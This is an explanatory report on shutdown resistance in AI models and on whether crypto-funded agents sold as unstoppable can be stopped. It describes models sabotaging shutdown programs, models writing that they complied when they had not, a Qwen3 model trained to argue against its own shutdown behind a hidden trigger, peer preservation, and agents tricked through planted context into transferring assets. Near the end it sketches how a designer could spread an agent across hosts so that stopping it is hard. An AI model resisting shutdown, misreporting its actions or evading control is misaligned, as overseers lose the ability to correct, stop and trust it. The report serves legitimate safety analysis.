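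Unlike the other defences, worst-case fine-tuning leaves the released model unchanged, so an attacker has no added safeguard to defeat. But the developer's conclusion can go out of date as people find better training methods or build better harnesses, and by then it is too late to reconsider the release. Casper and colleagues compare gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. OpenAI restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss because it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

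### Do these defences protect acceptance of shutdown?

Researchers designed and tested all of these defences for harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. Filtering is the least likely to help with shutdown, because accepting shutdown is a disposition, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering does not durably protect simple dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. Removing every mention of shutdown resistance from the training text might make a model less inclined to resist, but brief fine-tuning could presumably teach it to do so.

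Tamper-resistant training has better prospects in principle, because a developer could try to protect acceptance of shutdown in the same way as refusals. But it is hard to tell which training to block. Training examples in which an agent carries on with an innocent task contain nothing hazardous, and they may look much like those a legitimate company would use to make its agent more persistent.

Hoscilowicz describes a dilemma for open models. People can correct a model only if it responds to their instructions and training, but the more readily it does so, the more readily it also responds to an attacker. If nobody could retrain a model, attackers could not train it to resist shutdown, but an owner who discovered that it already resisted shutdown could not retrain it either.

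Before releasing a model, a developer could at least use worst-case fine-tuning to assess the risk. The developer would train the model to resist shutdown, put it in a harness, and test whether it gets any better at surviving. The result would depend mainly on the model's skill, and if it was worrying, the developer could still decide against release.

### The dispute over open models in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American models, and some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter against restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied that his company, Anthropic, had ever wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities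 a public good. But he did not sign the letter. He disputed its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

The failure of the defences supports Amodei on the narrow point that safeguards are harder to keep in place once the weights are public. The letter's signatories also have a case, since researchers need access to weights to test whether safeguards withstand tampering. Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions.

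By October, debate had shifted to what people do with open models after release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports researchers' view that China's embrace of such models is closing its gap with the United States. Tech Against Terrorism then published its tests of more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make. Open models scored about as well as closed ones, but every abliterated model failed. CBS News reported that Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after abliteration.

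Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make it harder to remove refusals from their models by abliteration, and public repositories to prohibit abliterated versions. It does not ask for an end to open releases, and in July it had argued for intervening where people distribute and evaluate models (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026). Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objected that some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research, and that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful". He said refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, leading closed models misclassified its requests as an attack and refused to help, so it turned to Chinese open models.

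Jernite's example shows that refusals can hurt defenders, but not that defenders need abliterated models, since the open models that helped may not have been abliterated. Tech Against Terrorism's scores measure whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. The group also found that an open model with its safeguards intact helped seven to eight times as often when the user claimed to be a researcher, so some people can get what they want without abliteration.

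A ban would hinder casual users more than determined ones, who can make an uncensored model at home in minutes. Hugging Face removed one account that had published 936 compressed uncensored models, but according to 10a Labs, copies are still circulating.

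## Can a model be trained to resist being switched off?

Researchers have trained small open models to argue against being switched off, and the training took little time. Some leading commercial models also resist shutdown in tests, although nobody set out to teach them that. It is much less certain that training can give a model a lasting aim of staying on that it would pursue in situations unlike its training examples.

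### Models that resist without special training

In July 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, asked several models to solve simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. A model could accept the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or disable the short program that carried it out. OpenAI's o3 disabled the program in 79 of 100 runs.

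The researchers then added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI reasoning models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they had the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, even without the instruction.

This kind of resistance may be a by-product of ordinary training. Palisade Research points out that models try many strategies during training and learn to get round obstacles to their objectives, and a shutdown in the middle of a task is one such obstacle. The models' own explanations fit this account. One model wrote that it had broken the instruction because it could not have finished the task otherwise. But such explanations are unreliable, since in other runs models wrote that they had followed the instruction when they had broken it.

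### Did the wording invite it?

Critics objected that the models had received conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. In response, the Palisade researchers rewrote the shutdown instruction in four ways to make clear which took priority. Resistance fell but often did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

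Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* took the objection further with a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if Gemini went straight on to the step that triggered the shutdown, without even a quick look around the computer first. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% with one. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came before the maths and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in every run. It also complied in every run when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

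In another test, the researchers returned to the original wording but sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it, so this result is good evidence that the models had resisted in order to finish the task.

The two groups' views are closer than this exchange suggests. Palisade raised a survival drive only as one hypothesis, and Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for staying on. They differ more over what to conclude. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade argues that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. The DeepMind investigators agree that such conflicts could cause harm, but they class this as a risk of accidents, not evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

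A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that clear instructions do not remove the underlying reasoning. The model still recognises that staying on would help it finish, but for now it gives more weight to its instructions. One of the investigators replied that the results can be explained by the model just noticing that this particular shutdown would stop this particular task. The disagreement matters less to someone launching an agent meant to be unstoppable than to a developer, because both sides accept that a model with a task may try to block an interruption. DeepMind's remedy is a carefully worded instruction, which the person launching such an agent would not want to write.

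### Newer models

Schlatter and colleagues later ran the test on thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of arguments that AI systems would be hard to shut down, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown mattered more than any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

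Thorstad gives four reasons for interpreting these figures cautiously. Nothing harmful was at stake in the test. It was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. The DeepMind team had also eliminated resistance with better instructions, although it did not test Grok 4.

These are good reasons to doubt the claim Thorstad examines, that a well-meaning company's model would refuse to shut down in a catastrophe. They are less reassuring about an agent whose owner wants it to keep running. Such an owner would leave out the instruction to comply, so the relevant figures are the 88% to 95%, not the low ones. In either case, the results are limited to one artificial task. Perez notes that the experiments show such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

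### Training a model to argue for staying on

In its original tests, Palisade used closed models and changed only their instructions. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of an open model in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for one graphics processor, on several thousand written conversations in which a user was thinking of shutting down, replacing or cutting back an AI system. If the model's instructions said that nobody would review its replies, the example reply argued against the change. Otherwise, it judged the decision on its merits and offered to help. Training took at most two and a half hours.

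In one of the examples, an engineering manager whose company is running out of money asks for help announcing the end of a $95,000-a-year AI documentation tool. The good reply tidies up the announcement. The other reply estimates that writing the documentation by hand would cost $180,000 a year in engineers' time, and suggests the manager use the figure to push back on the board or at least delay.

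This is resistance by persuasion. The original definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, which Thorstad sets out in four parts, covers it because it requires a system not to manipulate its programmers, as well as to tolerate being turned off. But this kind of resistance is hard to measure, as the example shows, because a consultant with no stake in the tool might give the same advice and might be right. The scoring guide gives the highest score for resistance to any reply that actively argues against the shutdown, so the score does not distinguish a self-serving objection from a sound one.

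Kane and colleagues made the resistant model to test whether an auditor could detect it. They also trained a control version that behaved well whatever its instructions said about review. They then tried ten ways of drawing out the hidden behaviour without the trigger, such as writing the first words of the model's reply for it. The resistant model and the control showed the behaviour at rates too similar to tell apart. Anyone who downloaded such a model and tested it in the usual ways could therefore mistake it for an ordinary one.

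Further training did distinguish the version with the hidden tendency from the control. The researchers trained both on 450 blatant examples of arguing against shutdown, allowing only about 5% of the adjustable weights to change, and the version with the hidden tendency picked up the behaviour faster. An auditor using this method has to know what behaviour to look for and does not learn what triggers it. The researchers also did not establish how often the method would miss a resistant model or raise a false alarm.

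Neither version had a machine to defend. The resistant one only wrote advice, which a user could ignore. A model's willingness to stay on is also separate from its ability to do so. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction about copying.

### Resistance as a side effect

Someone could also make a model more resistant to shutdown by accident. Fine-tuning on one subject sometimes changes a model's behaviour on others. In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws, and the models behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It includes many kinds of bad behaviour, so a model that shows it does not necessarily resist shutdown.

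In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would change a model's behaviour on some other subject. Resisting shutdown was one of eight target behaviours. After training Qwen3-1.7B on each set, they gave it 80 prompts, most of which announced that it would soon be shut down, paused or replaced. Another model scored each reply from 0 for acceptance to 1 for clear resistance.

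The search produced 6,575 working datasets, with at least 517 for each behaviour. Many looked as natural as real training data. When 21 machine-learning researchers read some of them and guessed what behaviour each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. About 72% of the datasets also raised the intended behaviour in all five of the other Qwen and Llama models that Ye and colleagues tried, the largest of which had about eight times as many weights as the original model.

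Datasets meant for other purposes often caused shutdown resistance as a side effect. In the sample the researchers read, one dataset in eight was designed to do so, but 67% caused it.

That figure is less alarming than it looks. Ye and colleagues believe that before fine-tuning, the model often answered questions about its own shutdown with a stock disclaimer, and that fine-tuning on almost anything made it more willing to engage. Some of its apparent acceptance of shutdown may therefore have been a failure to answer. If so, a model with its refusals removed might also talk about shutdown more freely, and score as more resistant, without being any harder to stop.

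The effects were often small as well. The untrained model's average score for resisting shutdown was below 0.06, and a dataset could qualify by raising it modestly. Some datasets did not produce the behaviour again when the researchers repeated the training. Each test was a single prompt and a single reply. The experiment is good evidence that harmless-looking data can change what a small model writes about shutdown, but it gives little reason to think that fine-tuning an open model for customer service will produce an agent that resists shutdown.

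But large developers do get surprises of this kind. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery, made only after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, that data meant to teach the model business skills had made it more dishonest.

### How far can an instruction reverse it?

A short added instruction can also have a large effect. In Hoscilowicz's Qwen3 study of January 2026, the larger chat model showed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown in about 82% of answers when encouraged to protect its task, but in 3% when told to accept being overridden. The rate also fell sharply in the other five models, including the two trained to reason at length, which are probably the closest to the models people use in agents. It fell from 73% to 4% in the larger of these two and from 82% to 10% in the smaller.

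Hoscilowicz uses these results to question whether models become harder to control as they become more capable. The restraining instruction worked at least as well on the larger chat and reasoning models as on the smaller ones. But two model sizes from one family are limited evidence for a claim about capability, and he warns against reading anything into differences of a few percentage points.

The study also had no neutral condition. Every model received one instruction or the other, so the results don't show how often it would have proposed avoiding shutdown with neither. The fall from 82% to 3% is the difference between encouraging this behavior and prohibiting it. A tendency created by an instruction may be easier to remove with another instruction than one that comes from training.

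The same responsiveness creates the dilemma for open models, because an attacker can steer them about as easily as their makers can. Hoscilowicz concludes that if open models become extremely capable while remaining this easy to steer, the main danger may be large-scale misuse by people rather than models that nobody can control. Someone who deliberately launches an uncontrollable agent relies on the model being easy to steer during setup, then tries to prevent anyone from steering it afterwards. Since a prompt is easy to undo, they might train the resistance into the weights.

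An instruction to accept being overridden, like Hoscilowicz's, might not work on a model trained to resist. Researchers could test this by giving such a model the instruction and seeing whether it still resists. Kane and colleagues' model changed its behaviour according to a single sentence about review, but they had trained it to do that.

### A stable goal or a learned role?

A model that resists shutdown might have a stable goal of staying on. It would then resist even in unfamiliar situations, use methods it had never seen in training, and give up other things to keep running. Alternatively, it might have learned to play a character who resists when the text it receives suggests that role. In that case, it would stop resisting if the text no longer suggested the role.

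The second account has some support. In another experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as though living in the nineteenth century. The data evidently brought out a whole character, of which the bird names were only one part. Some researchers explain emergent misalignment in the same way, though others attribute it to more ordinary features of how models learn from data. Fiction and online argument contain many machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model has many examples of such a character to draw on.

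Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, which the researchers call peer preservation. They suggest the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model's goal of keeping itself running would not easily explain why it protects others.

Telling models that shutdown would be permanent has had mixed effects on their resistance. When Palisade Research told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model it tested resisted substantially more. A model with a survival goal would behave this way, but so would one playing a character in a story, and the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. In the DeepMind test, the threat of being wiped and replaced made no difference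 once the instructions were clear.

The model may recognise the test in any of these experiments, which makes the results harder to interpret. In 89% of the DeepMind runs where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning to do so, its written reasoning questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that takes a shutdown for a puzzle may disable it without having any preference about staying on. But Palisade cites Anthropic research in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real, so an artificial test could understate the tendency as well as exaggerate it.

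A better test would put a model trained to resist shutdown in a harness with real work to do. The testers would keep the wording of the training examples out of the prompt. They would threaten the agent's operation both openly, such as with a shutdown notice, and in ways it would have to notice, such as a bill that nobody was going to pay. In some runs the work would already be finished, and in others resisting would mean doing the work badly. A model with a stable goal should resist in most of these cases, including after the work was done. A model playing a role should resist mainly where the scene resembled its training, and a model protecting its task should stop resisting once the task was complete.

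The materials for such a test largely exist. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for turning any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test, and applies it to seven closed and open models using two sets of standard programming tasks and recorded conversations with software developers. These tasks and conversations are much closer to real use than a list of maths problems, and a model should have more trouble recognising them as a test.

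Until someone runs a test of this kind on trained models, the learned role is the simpler explanation of what Kane's and Ye's models did, because they only wrote the sort of replies they had learned to write. A model playing a role can still do real damage if it has tools and the harness keeps supplying the same scene at every step, as an agent's prompt does. If a message changed the story, an agent playing a role might stop, while one with a stable goal would treat the message as another obstacle.

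Thorstad raises a related doubt about the classic argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these may outweigh the usefulness of surviving. The argument therefore needs assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how much each one counts. A developer who trains a model to respect people's wishes has some grounds for rejecting those assumptions. Someone building an agent to resist shutdown would try to make them true, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning gives enough control over a model's goals to do that.

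### Has anyone released such a model?

It is unclear whether anyone has publicly released a model trained specifically to refuse shutdown. Kane and colleagues trained one for research, but it resisted only in words and only when given certain instructions.

Ye and colleagues have published their whole collection of training datasets, including hundreds aimed at shutdown resistance, so that other researchers can learn to predict side effects before training a model. Anyone could use them to train a small model that objects somewhat more often to being shut down. But the effects are weak and the tests covered only single replies, so such a model would be of little use to someone who wanted an agent that keeps running.

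There may also be little demand for a model trained to resist shutdown, since a person who wants an agent to keep going can tell it to in the prompt.

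## Can crypto agents sold as unstoppable be stopped?

Since 2024, several projects have given AI agents their own cryptocurrency wallets and advertised them as free of human control. Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton are prominent examples, but somebody could have stopped any of them. The technology behind such agents is good at protecting their money and passwords, sometimes even from the person who launched them, but much worse at keeping them running.

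### The parts of an independent agent

An ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has a single private key, a long secret number that works like a password. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent technology on blockchains, explains that the key's holder has to sign every payment. The network checks the signature and not who produced it, so a program can hold the key as easily as a person can. But anyone with a copy of the key can spend the money, so an owner who keeps a copy can take the agent's money at any time.

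Newer kinds of account can also have rules, such as a spending limit. Allen and colleagues suggest such limits for agents, along with a circuit breaker that suspends an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. Someone who wants an unstoppable agent will leave these safeguards out.

The agent also needs a way to pay without a person entering card details. The rules browsers and websites use to communicate have always included a reply numbered 402, "Payment Required", but paying a few cents at a time never caught on. Allen and colleagues blame the effort of deciding whether each page was worth the money. A program can make such decisions instantly. The x402 protocol revives the 402 reply. The website responds with a price, the agent's software sends the payment, and the website delivers the page or service.

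Most of these payments are in stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar each. They make budgeting easier than Bitcoin does, but unlike Bitcoin, they are issued by companies that can intervene. Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, can freeze their tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. An agent could keep its savings in Bitcoin to avoid this, though it might still need stablecoins to pay its bills.

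ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents. It gives an agent a lasting identifier and provides places to record its reputation and the results of outside checks, so that strangers can decide whether to deal with it. Allen and colleagues point out that putting an agent's description of itself on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate. If someone switches the agent off, its registration remains on the blockchain. Much of this technology is also unfinished. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI had reached their final form, although developers often use drafts.

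A blockchain can hold an agent's money and registration, but a language model is too large to run there, so the agent has to rent a computer. Markets such as Akash and io.net let people rent out spare processors for cryptocurrency. In 2025 Akash reported average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud service, but according to Allen and colleagues nobody has compared the costs systematically. The main advantage for an agent designed to resist shutdown is that it can rent from someone else if one owner cuts it off. But every machine still has an owner who can do this, so the agent would have to move before it lost the old machine, or have a copy ready elsewhere.

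The last part is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor. The agent's software can generate the wallet's key inside it, so the person who launched the agent never sees the key and cannot spend the money. The software can generate the password to a social media account the same way.

A TEE's proof that a program ran unaltered doesn't show what the program does. If the developers built in a way to change the agent, the processor will still correctly certify the program. Outsiders would have to read the code to rule this out. They also have to trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the processor's keys and that nobody has found a way into the hardware.

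If the machine breaks for good and the wallet's key exists nowhere else, nobody, including a later copy of the agent, can ever spend the money. Sealing the key from everyone therefore protects the agent's money from theft but makes it easier to lose by accident.

### What a wallet does for autonomy

Allen and colleagues describe the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a misconception in the field. They distinguish an agent's ability to decide what to do, which current models have to a considerable degree, from its ability to withstand tampering and shutdown. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, can withstand both, but an agent running on somebody's server generally can't, even if it has a wallet. The wallet lets the agent pay without asking a person first, which software connected to an ordinary bank can also do.

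Calling these agents "self-sovereign" can hide the difference between controlling a wallet and being able to keep running without people. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) connects self-sovereignty with owning the keys to a wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses the term for a system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement, and calls such systems a near-term possibility. An agent with the only key to an empty wallet could meet the first description but not the second, because it could not pay for its own operation.

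### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, also known as Terminal of Truths, drew attention in 2024 as an agent that had acquired money. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, started it as performance art. According to *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), the agent ran an account on X (formerly Twitter) and became popular for its provocative and absurd posts. It asked for funding and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Hu and Rong, it then issued its own coin, GOAT, which reached a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024.

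The $50,000 was real money, but it came from one rich man, and another agent could hardly count on getting the same. The $1 billion was the coin's valuation, which is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Nobody has paid that total, and the holders could not all have sold at that price. The valuation doesn't show how many tokens the agent held or how much it could have sold them for. It also doesn't measure the agent's skill, since people buy a joke coin because they expect other people to want it. A coin that somebody else had launched in the agent's name might have done just as well.

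Figures for the whole industry also measure market value rather than income. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. Allen and colleagues report that ElizaOS, which began as an investment fund run by AI, reached a peak valuation of $2.7 billion. The fund never managed more than $22.9 million, which was money to invest rather than money the agent had earned.

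ElizaOS is also the name of a free harness that followed Truth Terminal's success. It made agents with wallets much easier to launch, and its users can keep the wallets' keys in TEEs. Spore.fun's agents ran on this harness.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computers with TEEs, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents", and one of its rules was that only AI could create AI. Each agent issued a meme coin on the Solana blockchain, opened an account on X, and promoted the coin there. It was supposed to use the proceeds to pay Phala for its computing.

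A Spore.fun agent could breed if its coin reached a valuation of $500,000. The software copied the agent's settings, randomly changed some, such as how often it posted, and used them to launch offspring with their own coins. Breeding changed settings in the harness and did not retrain a model. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as two weeks, was supposed to destroy itself. Spore.fun's agents were therefore not designed to be unstoppable, since traders could end one by not buying its coin.

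The target was also easier to reach than it sounds. If a coin has a billion tokens and the latest buyer paid a twentieth of a cent for one, its valuation is $500,000, however little money has changed hands. One of the developers told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that the coins of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost at once. Buyers can't have learned much about the agents in that time, so breeding depended largely on market sentiment.

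The agents produced thirteen descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, almost five months after the launch, none of the thirteen was still running, but the original agent was. Its coin was valued at $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072.

This is good evidence that an agent of this kind can run for months. The agent published 17,214 posts between January and April, nearly all of them replies. It is less clear that it earned enough to cover its costs. The wallet's balance on one day doesn't show where the money came from, how much of it the agent could have spent, or what the agent had paid Phala. Some of the money may have come from failed offspring. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that whatever remained in their wallets went back to the parent, although Hu and Rong describe a common treasury.

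People intervened repeatedly in Spore.fun, which Phala advertises as evolution without human intervention. The first problem was that traders and bots known as snipers watched the public wallets that paid for new coins and bought the first tokens before anyone else could, ruining the earliest launches. A hasty patch for the second generation spread the money over seven possible launches and picked the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers felt cheated. In the third generation, the software abandoned any launch with suspicious buying and announced a coin only when demand looked genuine. People made these changes, although on the project's own theory natural selection should have dealt with the snipers.

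Holders of a parent's coin also voted on the traits of its offspring. Every reply an agent received on X went into its memory and influenced what it wrote later. The TEE stopped people from editing the memory directly, but hostile users could still plant material there by replying. This could also have put the money at risk. Allen and colleagues cite research in which attackers tampered with the context of ElizaOS agents and got them to transfer assets. Sealing the key offers limited protection against such attacks, because the deceived agent signs the transfer itself.

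### Automaton

In February 2026 a project called Conway Research released *Automaton*, which its developers describe as an AI that can support itself, replicate and evolve "without needing a human". They also write in its documentation that it must earn money to keep running: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

A person installs the program and gives the agent a name and its first instructions. The software creates an Ethereum wallet, gets access to a hosting service called Conway Cloud, and registers the agent under ERC-8004. The agent then runs in the usual agent loop. It can use a computer, register web addresses, make payments and rewrite its own code. It can also start new agents and fund a wallet for each.

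The agent's balance determines what it can do. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit runs low, the software switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. When credit is close to zero, the agent does as little as possible while it looks for income, and at zero it stops. The cheaper model is likely to be worse at finding paid work, so the switch could make it harder for the agent to earn money when it most needs to.

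Three laws are supposed to keep the agent honest as it seeks income. The first forbids harming people and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its income through work that others pay for willingly, and the third forbids deception. Conway Research calls the laws immutable, and the software prevents the agent from editing them, but anyone can download the code, change the laws and launch the modified agent. The laws might restrain an agent whose owner means well, but they offer no protection against someone who wants a destructive one.

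The person who launches an Automaton also keeps some control over it. Conway Research gives the creator full rights to inspect the changes an agent makes to itself, and supplies commands for checking its status, reading its logs and adding money. A creator can keep an agent running indefinitely by topping up its credit, although the documentation says that honest work is the only way for it to survive. A long-running Automaton may therefore be living on its creator's money rather than its own earnings, and Conway Research gets paid for the computing in either case.

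The documentation gives no figures for what any Automaton earned or how long one ran. SourcePulse's *automaton*, a page tracking the project's popularity, listed 4,524 GitHub stars about three months after the project's creation, which shows that many developers found it interesting. Sigil, the project's creator, reported buying more servers to give the agents room. That may reflect demand, but it also shows that the agents still needed a human to buy servers.

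### Agents that outlive their owners

Two papers from August 2026 are about what would happen if an agent kept running after its owner died. Botao Amber Hu, who also co-wrote the study of Spore.fun, wrote each with different collaborators. Both are speculative design, which explores a possible future through detailed fiction, and neither documents an agent that has outlived its owner.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point out that a blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. An agent that earns more than it spends would keep trading after its owner's death. With nobody watching as its memory grew or its underlying model changed, it might gradually stop doing what the owner had wanted. Hu and Fangting call such an agent feral. In their view, it can go bankrupt but cannot die, and anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money.

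That is true of the wallet but not of the agent. If the host has wiped the agent's server, money sent to its wallet stays there. To revive the agent, someone would need a surviving copy of its software, a machine to run it on, and access to its key. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun as proof that agents that cover their own costs already exist, but most of Spore.fun's agents lasted less than five months, even though their developers were alive and looking after them.

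The paper centres on a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting test the standard by alternately inventing attacks and repairs. In one attack, thieves forge a death certificate to inherit someone's agents, so the standard adds more witnesses and a waiting period. In the last, an agent hires people to pose as its heir and becomes its own owner. Every repair requires a stronger check that somebody is human, and none of them prevents further attacks.

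They also suggest a more practical response, isolating the agent. Websites that give access to blockchain services could stop serving it, and stablecoin issuers could freeze its money. This implies that ordinary companies would still have considerable power over what an agent can do, even if nobody could switch it off.

In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine a will that starts an agent once witnesses confirm a death. The agent would spend only the return on an endowment, so it would never have to earn anything. A $100,000 fund that returned 4% would give it $4,000 a year for computing. This is a more plausible way for an agent to keep running for a long time than selling meme coins, because it requires one person with savings and no commercial talent from the agent.

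Hu and Long built a website where people can draft such a will and try it out in a simulation, but the site never activates an agent. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones. Another, whose family venerated its ancestors, hoped that grandchildren would send the agent cryptocurrency as an offering. So people may have harmless reasons for wanting an agent that nobody can switch off.

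The paper cites Phala and Venice.ai, which also hosts an uncensored model, as evidence that an agent can already buy its own computing without anyone's permission. An agent that relied on them could keep running only while these companies, or others like them, stayed in business and accepted its money. Hu and Long note that existing digital versions of the dead disappear when a server bill goes unpaid.

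### Which ways of stopping them still work

Asking is the least dependable way to stop these agents. Ayrey could presumably have changed Truth Terminal's instructions whenever he liked, but Spore.fun's agents had no owner they were supposed to obey. Replies on X affected what those agents wrote, but nobody could rely on a reply to stop them. Automaton's third law warns the agent against obeying strangers, so a request from a victim would probably fail. A request from its creator has a better chance, but the laws give the creator a right to inspect the agent and do not mention a right to shut it down.

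Killing the process would stop all three. Truth Terminal needed a computer, and whoever ran that computer could turn it off. Phala's network hosted Spore.fun's agents and their models, so the people running its machines could have ended the experiment without learning a key. Conway Research can shut down the machines in Conway Cloud, and someone who runs an Automaton at home can close the program. The TEE makes a difference only for Spore.fun, where it would have protected the agents' money but not prevented a shutdown.

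X could have badly hurt Truth Terminal and Spore.fun by closing their accounts, because their income depended on publicity. It could have done this even if no human knew the passwords. Automaton depends on more suppliers. Conway Cloud provides its server, web addresses and access to models, and takes payment in stablecoins, which an issuer can freeze. Of the models that Conway Research lists, Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed, so their developers could refuse to serve its agents. The exception is Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, so the agent could run it elsewhere.

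Cryptocurrency that has no issuer is much harder to freeze. Hu and Fangting note that in 2016 Ethereum's users could stop a rogue smart contract, The DAO, only by changing the rules of the whole network, and that many objected. Users are unlikely to do that to freeze one agent's wallet, but a hosting company can still refuse the agent's payments.

It is feasible to remove every copy of the agents that were running, but not every copy of the software. New Automatons that an agent starts in Conway Cloud run on the same company's machines as the original, so Conway Research could delete them all. It could not delete the copies of the code that other people have made, and copies of ElizaOS could not all be deleted either. Anyone can use either program to launch another agent, though it would start with a new key and without the old agent's money.

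A more careful designer could close some of these gaps by combining existing parts. The agent would run an open-weight model, keep its savings in a currency without an issuer, and maintain copies in TEEs on machines with unrelated owners. Stopping it would then require finding every host and persuading each one to shut down its copy. Allen and colleagues call agents that cannot be shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents", whether somebody launched them that way or they escaped. They consider how to detect and stop such agents on decentralised machines an open research problem. Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton don't meet that definition, because each relied on a host that could shut it down.

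## Who would launch an uncontrolled AI on purpose, and why?

The people behind ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal and Spore.fun seem to have wanted amusement, art, money or attention. Some researchers expect that someone with worse intentions will eventually launch a far more capable agent and give up control of it. Good evidence exists for some of the motives that could lead a person to do this, but very little for others.

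### Why alignment research would not be enough

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers intend. If it succeeded, a careful company could build a very capable AI without fearing that it would turn on people. Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, argues that this would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. (Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, later led the work on the *International AI Safety Report*.)

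Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match human intelligence. It would then overtake people, because a computer can run many copies of a program and pool what they learn. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Once they can build a superintelligent one, somebody could give it a goal that leaves out human welfare, perhaps just by typing it in. That could happen by mistake, but Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone who wants to destroy all or part of humanity to create one deliberately. Such people are rare and currently lack the means to do this, but a publicly available recipe for building such a system would give them the means.

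Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, turns the argument into a calculation. He asks experts to put a probability on four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations stay roughly as they are:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
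- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

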